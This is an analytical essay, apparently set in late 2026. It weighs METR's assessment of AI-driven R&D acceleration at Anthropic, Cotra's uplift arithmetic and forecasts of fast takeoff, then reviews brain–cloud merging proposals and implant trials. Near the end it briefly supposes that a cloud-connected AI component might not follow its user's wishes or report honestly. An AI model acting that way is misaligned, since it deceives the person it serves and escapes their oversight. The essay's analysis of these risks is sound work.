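Kwa thought a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher was a reasonable central estimate. He noted that code output per person had risen from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so longer code probably explains little of the later rise. His formula also leaves out AI's help with other work. Still, on either reading, most of the eightfold gain in code output does not carry over to research.

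Asking people how much AI helps them raises a similar problem. People surveyed by METR (2026) typically said that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive subjects. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free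 use of their models.

METR's main published measure is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Such an index uses a large table of test scores to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model. This puts models that took different tests on one scale, which can still measure improvement after the best models have mastered the older tests. If a company's scores form a straight line over time, its models are improving at a steady rate, and if the line becomes steeper, improvement has sped up.

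Anthropic's line became 1.9 times as steep after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, the company made as much progress in the following year as in the two years before. Anthropic had recently reported 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

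The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting lines to the scores. Based partly on evidence it could not publish, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most project staff shared this view, but some disagreed.

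METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, Infobae reports. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This makes sense, because the models that staff now credit with the largest gains did not exist then.

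So far, AI has contributed mostly by assisting people. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It saw no shortage of ideas, compute or data that would halt progress within a year, but it has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived.

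Staff at Anthropic report a much larger effect than METR does. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

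The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The claim is true if Anthropic would do equally well without AI but with technical staff who could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The post concludes that this is very unlikely. Staff who answered a quick poll probably had a less demanding definition in mind.

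### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than METR would like.

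McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons are plausible, but the company also had a large financial interest in how the report read, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

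The conflict extends beyond this one report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought substantial control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

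METR's conclusion is more credible than a company's claim about itself because METR saw the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public and because, as thezvi reports, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But neither fact helps an outsider check the 80% figure. METR also says the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

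### Does the index show a lasting acceleration?

METR lists three reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. First, causes other than AI may matter more than it thought. Second, the index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may have improved faster at these than at other tasks. Third, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

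It also gives reasons why the true figure could be higher. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, automation of more research tasks could speed up progress again, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

The public index's history is another reason for caution. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score among all developers grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That was also nearly a doubling, and it began when AI systems could do far less of the work of AI research than they can today. A steeper line alone is therefore weak evidence of its cause. Showing that AI is the cause requires ruling out the alternatives, and most of METR's evidence on them, apart from training compute, is not public.

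In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) objected to the shape of METR's line. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of models than the earlier Claude Opus series, and a larger model can bring a single jump in ability without changing how fast the company improves afterwards. dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos. A jump alone did not fit, because the unreleased models kept improving too quickly, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well.

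The choice of line changes the forecast. If the pace has risen 1.9 times, Anthropic will make nearly two years of progress at its former pace in the coming year. If part of last year's gain was a one-time jump, it will make about 1.6 years' worth, unless it produces another jump. There are too few recent models to tell which line is right, but both lines show an acceleration.

### Anthropic's threshold

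It matters whether the true figure is just under or just over two, because a doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Overall progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

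METR has questioned Anthropic's reasoning about this risk before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its wording. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that substantial acceleration could come before full automation.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among recent changes to the policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of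 Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but misleading, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. In early November, the company wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

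Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether it has depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with an average over March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic improved faster than that average for a sustained part of the earlier period, doubling the average would fall short of the threshold. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of where it stands.

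### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra also argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Each of the four steps in her calculation adds an assumption.

1. AI causes most of the doubling. Cotra takes this from METR, whose reasons Anthropic redacted.
2. Capability depends on software multiplied by training compute. Suppose that better software and larger training runs each used to contribute a threefold gain every year, or ninefold together. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold gain. If training compute still grows threefold, software has to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of its former progress. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, it would need to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra therefore begins with 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range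 to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
3. Labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better software. Each then has an exponent of ½, as in Kwa's formula. To make software progress three times as fast with the same compute for experiments, a company needs nine times the labour. The range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
4. Ideas become harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is about 10 times.

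The last step is the least exact. If each doubling of software makes further progress about a quarter slower, as in an earlier example of the growth equation, one extra doubling raises the required uplift by about 74%. Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would become 7 to 16, so 10 is a reasonable choice.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Having ten times the staff would achieve less, because people get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

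Her answer is very sensitive to its inputs. The table shows the required labour uplift before the fourth step, assuming that software and training compute previously contributed equally.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Software speed-up needed | Uplift if labour matters twice as much as experiments | Uplift if they matter equally | Uplift if labour matters half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
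| 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 3.3 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 11 | 25 | 125 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore consistent with a gain of anywhere from less than 3-fold to 25-fold, even if Cotra is right about the relative importance of labour and experiments. The calculation could have matched almost any answer the staff gave, so the surprisingly close agreement Cotra notes between her figure of 10 and the 12-fold gain in the staff polls adds little evidence.

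The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. METR's published statement rules out faster growth only in training compute. If compute for experiments also grew faster, it caused part of the acceleration, and AI's help to researchers contributed less than the calculation implies.

If the assumption holds, METR's result is some evidence that compute is a less tight bottleneck than in the earlier example, at least at Anthropic's present level of automation. Labour and compute were complements in that example, and no amount of labour could more than double the speed of research, so a threefold gain in software progress from labour alone would be impossible.

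### Would the acceleration compound?

Cotra expects researchers to speed up further as AI improves. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers this much sooner than most outside researchers have projected.

This forecast depends on how much each round of progress increases the pace. Suppose Anthropic now makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. The table shows how long the next ten years' worth would take under four invented assumptions.

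| Change in pace after each former year's worth of progress | Time for ten years' worth |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| 10% faster | 3.4 years |
| 50% faster | 18 months |
| Twice as fast | 12 months |

All four rows begin with the same doubled pace, so METR's central finding fits them all equally well. The finding supports claim 1, that AI speeds up AI research, because it compares two average rates. Claim 2, that the speed-up sustains itself, requires AI to keep raising the rate. The evidence for that is the recent rise in some growth rates that METR mentions, but the public cannot judge how large that rise is.

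The staff polls allow a rough check on whether AI self-improvement sustains itself. Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain at 4 times with Mythos Preview in the spring and 12 times with the newest internal model in October. The recent slope on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so Anthropic's models gained roughly 15 points between the two estimates. A threefold rise in productivity over 15 points is about 8% per point. Cunningham and colleagues' analysis of the economics of self-improvement puts the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at about 15% per point, though other plausible inputs lower it to about 7%. Even if the polls are accurate, they do not clearly show that the loop sustains itself. The comparison also assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as one on Epoch's.

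Thezvi finds the extrapolation more convincing than this arithmetic makes it seem. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck ahead and that the evidence METR found most persuasive is missing from the public version. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who follow the subject closely have recently expected too little. That is a reason to take Cotra's scenario seriously, but it does not show which row of the table is right.

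### Naam's critique and the unreleased models

Ramez Naam set out the sceptical reading in September, before METR's report. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI, but saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the public data. He argued that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep progress at its present pace. On this view, AI could make researchers several times as productive while the trend stayed straight.

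The public index fits his description. Epoch AI's September figures show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is hardly faster than before, although the second half of the period includes the months when METR found AI contributing most at Anthropic.

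METR's data weaken this part of Naam's case. From Anthropic's released models alone, one can still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged, as thezvi concedes. The data on unreleased models rule that out. They also show how public trends can lag behind progress inside companies, since a company may use a model for its own research for months before anyone outside can test it.

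But METR studied a single company. Anthropic could have doubled its pace partly by catching up with competitors, so the best score in the industry might not have accelerated at all. METR also notes that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, which supports this explanation. The public trend and METR's result are compatible, and only similar access to other companies would show whether the acceleration is industry-wide.

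Naam's second argument concerns the kind of work AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with new data from OpenAI and Google on how people use AI inside those companies. The forecasts include AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid automation, and extrapolations of METR's time horizon. They imply that by next year AI systems should complete tasks that would take a person years. Naam found that real research tasks are messier and that AI systems complete only much shorter ones. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

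He blames benchmarks for favouring tidy problems that a computer can mark. METR has said its own tasks have a similar bias. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

METR's assessment does not refute this second argument, because Anthropic's index also consists of tasks that are easy to check. According to thezvi, a doubled pace of progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, while Naam says AI systems are far behind it. Both can be right, because thezvi is comparing the speed of research and Naam is comparing the length of tasks that AI completes alone. A researcher can still gain a great deal by giving AI an hour's work at a time and correcting its mistakes.

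The two accounts can be only partly reconciled. If AI gives researchers a tenfold uplift, everything they still do themselves, including checking the AI's work, must fit into a tenth of the time their work used to take. This does not fit easily with OpenAI's experience, where people had to intervene in more than half of the successful longer tasks. Either Anthropic's models and methods are well ahead of OpenAI's, or the uplift is closer to the lower figures in the table than to 10. Naam could not test this because Anthropic has not released task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

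## Proposals to extend the brain with cloud computing

Advocates of a cloud-connected mind want to link the brain directly to remote computers, whereas researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI work with AI systems through screens and keyboards. The idea grew out of older proposals for close cooperation between people and computers, which required no surgery.

### Thinking with a computer

In 1960, using a computer usually meant handing over a program and waiting for a printout. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted something more like a conversation with a colleague. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he compared this partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which need each other.

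Licklider's evidence came from a record of his own work in 1957. He spent about 85% of the time he counted as thinking on preparing to think. For example, to compare six experiments on hearing speech over noise, he spent several hours converting the results to a common measure, then saw the answer within seconds. A computer that did all such preparation instantly would have made him almost seven times as fast. He admitted that one person was a poor sample.

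J. C. R. Licklider expected people to set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers calculated, drew graphs and tested models against data. He also imagined a network of computer centres that would store libraries and programs and serve many users over rented lines, much like today's cloud computing.

Licklider thought the partnership would be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and cited an Air Force study group that expected them to do militarily significant thinking by 1980. He estimated that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, but said it could be 10 or 500. Later advocates of merging with machines make the more ambitious claim that it is a lasting solution.

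Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory Hanson later cited in his debate with Yudkowsky, treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as a single system in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), so a new tool might help little until people changed their methods to suit it. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) defines the aim as helping people understand and solve complex problems.

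Engelbart also observed that people can affect the world only through limited motor channels, and that they act on what they learn through limited senses. Advocates of brain implants now want to widen those channels. Engelbart worked on screens, the mouse and better ways to organise documents.

### When does a tool become part of a mind?

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that some tools are literally part of their users' minds. Andy Clark is a philosopher of cognitive science, and David Chalmers later reconstructed Good's argument.

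Clark and Chalmers's first example comes from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with an implant that rotates shapes as quickly as the button does. They argued that if the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, so does the work done with the button, because the only difference is whether it happens inside or outside the skull.

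They then extended the argument to beliefs, a step that the philosopher Brie Gertler considers more contentious. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Inga remembers the address. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto also believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. They identified four features that make his case convincing:

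1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents are relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary, and thought the internet would usually fail to meet several of them. The table applies the conditions to two newer cases.

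| Condition | Otto's notebook | A chatbot used now and then | A permanent link to the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Easy access | Yes | Mostly | Yes, while the connection works |
| Automatic acceptance | Yes | Unwise | Probably |
| Earlier conscious acceptance | Yes | No | Only for stored memories |

New ideas from the cloud would fail the fourth condition because the person could not have accepted them before. The Tetris argument fits such ideas better because it concerns the process of thinking and has no condition about the past.

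The extended-mind thesis also weakens the case for implants. Clark and Chalmers imagined a woman, Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She still has beliefs, so the speed of a connection does not determine whether the information at the other end belongs to the mind. If they are right, a phone could be part of a person's mind without an implant, though an implant might make the connection faster.

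The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa rejected the thesis, arguing that being coupled to a mind is not the same as being part of one. A mathematician's pencil may affect every step of a calculation, but that does not mean the pencil does any of the thinking. They also argued that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, while thoughts have meaning of their own. Human memory also has distinctive patterns that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Their objection and Clark's reply both appear in *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010).

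Clark replied that a single neuron does not think by itself any more than a pencil does, and that each part matters for what it contributes to the whole system.

Adams and Aizawa are right that a connection alone does not make something part of a mind, so a wireless link to a data centre would not be enough. But their other arguments are stronger against a notebook than against a simulated piece of brain, which could form its own representations and might have the same patterns of recall as the original. Whether the cloud part belonged to the mind would therefore depend on how it worked.

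### Kurzweil's extra layers

Ray Kurzweil proposes a four-step plan to add artificial layers to the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought.

1. **The neocortex is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers.** Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* describes about 300 million of them, each made of roughly a hundred neurons. When someone reads, the lowest recognise strokes, those above them recognise letters and then words, and the highest recognise things like irony.
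2. **Tiny robots reach the brain through its capillaries.** Kurzweil expects this in the 2030s and has suggested building the robots from strands of DNA, as Miles reports in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*.
3. **The robots connect the top of the hierarchy to the cloud.** They would communicate wirelessly with simulated recognisers, which would form new layers above the natural ones. Kurzweil gave the example of meeting Google's co-founder Larry Page and wanting to say something clever. His own 300 million recognisers would not be enough, so he would borrow a billion for two seconds.
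4. **The artificial part keeps growing.** Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, predicts that it will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the connection first becomes possible, and that people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

Kurzweil calls this expansion of human intelligence the singularity. He uses the word as a metaphor for a change that people cannot comprehend at their present level of intelligence, and says that it does not imply infinite growth. Unlike Vinge, he expects people to adapt, because their minds would improve along with the technology.

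Kurzweil's dates follow the falling price of computing. He says the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 16 months. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain takes ten doublings, or about 13 years at that rate, which matches the time from 2032 to 2045. But these are gains in computing power, so Thorstad's objection to treating hardware as a measure of intelligence also applies here.

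Kurzweil expects more layers to produce better ideas mainly because of an evolutionary precedent in which, he argues, the neocortex grew and humans gained language, art and science. The precedent is encouraging but loose, because evolution shaped the larger brain over many generations and each child still spends years learning to use it. Nobody has added a working layer to an adult's neocortex, so nobody knows whether the existing layers could learn to use one.

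The robots face more immediate problems. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Miles that Kurzweil's timeline was too early. The robots would need a power source and a way to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies. They would also have to avoid damaging the proteins and sugars in the tiny spaces between brain cells.

### An engineering design

Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019) worked out a version of the idea in much more detail in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. They proposed three kinds of robot that would stay in the brain and a fourth that would deliver the smallest of these. Sizes in the table are in cubic micrometres; a robot of 10 cubic micrometres would be about two thousandths of a millimetre across.

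| Robot | Number | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobot | about 86 billion, one per neuron | 10 | Sits where a neuron's electrical pulses usually begin and records them |
| Gliabot | about 85 billion, if there is one per glial cell | 10 | Monitors the glial cells, which support neurons, and helps relay data |
| Synaptobot | about 242 trillion, one per synapse | 0.5 | Records the timing and strength of signals at the connections between neurons |
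| Transport robot | about 1 trillion | 20 | Delivers 24 synaptobots per trip, over about ten trips |

Medical staff would inject the robots into a blood vessel. The robots would travel to the brain, leave the bloodstream and enter cells. The synaptobots would pass their data to the endoneurobots, and a network of optical fibres inside the brain would carry it to transmitters. An external supercomputer would receive the signals and communicate with the cloud.

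These figures imply that the synaptobots alone would take up about 120 cubic centimetres, or 9% of the volume of the brain's cells. The optical fibres would add another 30 cubic centimetres. To make room, they would have to displace fluid that the brain needs, and the skull holds only about 150 cubic centimetres of it.

Martins and colleagues estimate that the brain's synapses process about 55,000 trillion bits per second. A transatlantic cable they describe carries 160 trillion bits per second, so sending all the data from one brain would take about 345 such cables. They propose sending only the data relevant to a particular use, and they expect the connection to the cloud to be the main bottleneck.

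However, the size of the problem is very uncertain, because published estimates of the brain's electrical data rate range from about 150 billion bits per second to two billion billion times that. At the lowest estimate, a single transatlantic cable could serve about a thousand brains.

Distance causes a further delay. A signal takes about 90 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back. A neuron firing 400 times a second, near the usual maximum, would fire 36 times before the reply arrived. Simulated layers would probably have to run in a nearby data centre or do work that could tolerate the delay.

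Some parts of this plan already existed in 2019. Researchers had injected flexible electronic mesh into brain tissue through a fine needle and monitored individual neurons for eight months or more. Groups of three people had also cooperated on a Tetris-like game by sending yes-or-no decisions from brain to brain. Electrodes on the scalp detected the senders' decisions, and magnetic pulses delivered them to the receiver, with an average accuracy of 81% across five groups. Sending yes-or-no decisions is still very far from sharing thoughts. *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures* notes that some people doubted the validity of the data from early experiments of this kind.

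Both the robots and the factory that would mass-produce them are hypothetical, though Martins and colleagues mention an international collaboration that aims to build the first such factory. Getting the robots into the brain is another unsolved problem. Blood vessels there have a tightly sealed lining, with reported gaps of about half a thousandth of a millimetre, a quarter of the width of an endoneurobot. Martins and colleagues suggest that the robots could squeeze through as white blood cells do. Results with ordinary nanoparticles are discouraging, because at least 90% of those injected into a vein end up in other tissues and organs before they can reach the brain.

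The paper concludes that existing techniques cannot provide a complete interface, even with foreseeable improvements. It calls the robotic version "conceivable" within 20 to 30 years, or between 2039 and 2049, so even the robots' enthusiastic designers allowed more time than Kurzweil does. The robots are also designed mainly to record, while Kurzweil's plan requires writing signals into the brain that its neurons can use.

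### The argument for merging

Kurzweil argues that connecting the neocortex to the cloud would make AI an extension of people instead of a competitor. Elon Musk made a similar argument when he launched the implant company Neuralink. He reasoned that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people in the position of house cats. He argued that people have already merged with computers to some extent through their phones, but that the connection is very slow, especially for sending information, because they type with their thumbs. He thought a fast direct link would let AI act on each person's wishes and keep people relevant.

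Timing is a problem for this argument. Kurzweil expects AI to surpass human intelligence before the cloud connection becomes available, and the most aggressive forecasts based on Anthropic's progress put superintelligence about a year away. If it came that soon, people would have to live alongside it for some time without the connection. Advocates can reply that advanced AI would help develop the interface much faster. That may be true, but people would then be relying on the superintelligence before they had the connection meant to protect them.

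### Would a faster connection help?

Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence in his 2014 book. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* summarises his view that brain–computer interfaces were unlikely to produce it. One reason was that people can already take in information quickly. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, by Bostrom's figure, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Sending the brain more data would not help people think faster unless the rest of the brain improved as well.

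Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the senses gather at least a billion bits per second, while human behaviour proceeds at about 10. A typist who produces 120 words a minute works at roughly that rate, assuming five characters to a word and one bit of new information per character. If thinking itself sets the limit, most of the capacity of a faster connection out of the brain would go unused.

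This is a problem for Musk's argument, which depends on typing being much slower than thought. Paradromics, which develops brain implants, responds that the richness of the experience matters too, not only the number of bits needed to complete a task. It also argues that the brain has no single inner area to plug into, so an implant has to work with the existing sensory and motor systems. This is a good reason to build a high-quality visual implant for a blind person, but it does not show that an implant would make a healthy person think faster.

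Many of the benefits are also available without surgery. Chess players who want a computer's help can simply look at its suggestions, as an interviewee points out in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?*

A better reply for Kurzweil is that he wants to add new thinking capacity beyond the bottleneck, so the 10-bit limit on behaviour would not necessarily restrict what happened in the cloud. Bostrom anticipated this reply. He argued that upgrading everything the brain uses to understand information would amount to building an artificial brain, and anyone who could do that would already have human-level AI. Connecting the brain to the cloud might still be worthwhile, but the AI would provide the extra intelligence.

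### Can brains exchange thoughts?

Bostrom's other main objection was that brains have no shared format. Computers can exchange files because they follow the same standards, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, and a single idea may be spread across many connections. There is no standard set of connections for French, for example, because each speaker's French depends on everything else that person's brain has learned. This is a problem for a proposal by Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, who has suggested that nanobots could load French into a brain through the bloodstream. Copying one speaker's connections into another brain could produce nonsense.

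An interface could instead learn to translate, with software looking for patterns in one person's brain activity while the brain adapted to the signals coming back, much as people learn to use a new sense or tool. Existing implants rely on software that learns to interpret an individual's signals. Martins and colleagues would go further and begin with a detailed map of each person's brain.

These replies show that communication may be possible without a format. They also suggest that the process would be much more like learning than downloading. If a brain needs years of practice to use its new layers well, borrowing a billion recognisers would not help Kurzweil much in the two seconds before Larry Page arrived.

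### Who would be doing the thinking?

If the connection works as Kurzweil hopes and the artificial part has a thousand times the brain's capacity, the brain provides about 0.1% of the total. After a millionfold expansion, it provides about one part in a million. If the artificial part could work without the brain, losing the brain would hardly affect the system's results.

Competition could then leave the brain out of most decisions. If the cloud part prepares a decision in a millisecond and the brain takes a second to approve it, the merged person makes about one decision per second, while an AI system without a person attached makes a thousand. A merged person who wanted to keep up would have to stop checking most decisions.

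Advocates can answer that a small part of a system may still direct the rest, as a captain directs a ship while supplying almost none of the power that moves it. A person could choose a goal and leave the cloud to work out the details, which is close to Licklider's division of labour. But Licklider said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A captain also has to understand where the ship is going, whereas a person who can absorb only a tiny fraction of what the cloud part does would have to trust it to follow their wishes and report honestly.

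Merging brains with cloud computing would still leave the problem of making a superintelligence faithful to human goals, and would add the question of who controls the computers. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On that view, a cloud provider that altered or switched off its service would be tampering with its customers' minds.

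### Would the enhanced person be the same person?

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider imagined a shop called the Center for Mind Design, where customers could buy enhancements to their minds, and asked whether a customer would still be the same person afterwards. If not, an enhancement might kill the customer and replace them with someone more intelligent.

Kurzweil holds that people are patterns of information. The atoms in a body constantly change, but the pattern persists, like the shape water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream. Schneider objected that a machine could copy the pattern, which would produce two people who could not both be the original. Enhancement also changes the pattern, so anyone who holds this view has to say which changes a person can survive, and Schneider found no satisfactory rule. She added that nobody knows whether artificial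 parts can support consciousness, so replacing the wrong part of the brain might end it.

Chalmers had already given a more optimistic argument in his 2010 paper. He imagined surgeons replacing 1% of a brain each month with artificial parts that worked exactly the same way. The person would behave normally throughout, and it is hard to pick a month in which they would cease to exist. Chalmers thought this gradual replacement offered the best chance of surviving a move from a biological brain to a computer.

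His example addresses the worry about new materials better than the worry about new abilities, because the artificial parts do exactly what the old ones did, while Kurzweil's layers would change how the person thinks. Small steps can also add up to a large difference, so the person at the end may not be the same one, even if no month was obviously the original person's last.

Another reply draws on Clark and Chalmers, who argued that the notebook is part of Otto himself, not just of his memory. A self that already extends into the world could grow by adding cloud layers without being replaced. This reply fits the early stages of Kurzweil's plan, when the original brain is still present and working. It helps less with a millionfold expansion, in which the original brain might contribute nothing noticeable.

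The philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether identity should matter so much. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that people should care about the connections between their present and future minds, such as memories, intentions and character, and that these connections come in degrees. A modest enhancement might preserve almost all of them and an extreme one very few. On this view, someone considering a millionfold expansion would not need to find the exact point at which they would become another person, but would still have reason to ask how much of what they care about would remain.

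An experiment could show whether an enhanced person kept their memories, habits and values, but it could not settle Schneider's question of whether they were still the same person. A new person with the original's memories would also sincerely claim to be the original.

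## What brain implants and human–AI experiments have measured

Kurzweil's plan and the argument for merging with AI both assume that a faster link between brain and computer would let people think or do more. Trials of brain implants have measured how fast today's links are. Other experiments have measured what people gain from using AI through an ordinary screen.

### How an implant turns brain activity into words

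Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An implant reads from the brain by detecting spikes through electrodes, and writes to it by sending small currents through electrodes to trigger spikes. Writing is usually harder because the rest of the brain has to make sense of an artificial signal.

One of the most thoroughly documented implants belongs to a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. It had left him paralysed and very hard to understand. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how his speech becomes text:

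1. Four small grids of 64 electrodes each sit in the area of his brain that controls the speech muscles. They measure voltage 30,000 times a second.
2. A computer counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the strength of the signal, which gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network converts these numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English.
4. Language models find the most likely words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
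5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read them aloud.

The system decodes attempts to speak, not private thoughts. The man has to try to move his mouth but does not need to make a sound. He found silent mouthing less tiring than trying to speak aloud, and it raised his speed from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. He moves a cursor by imagining that he is moving his hand.

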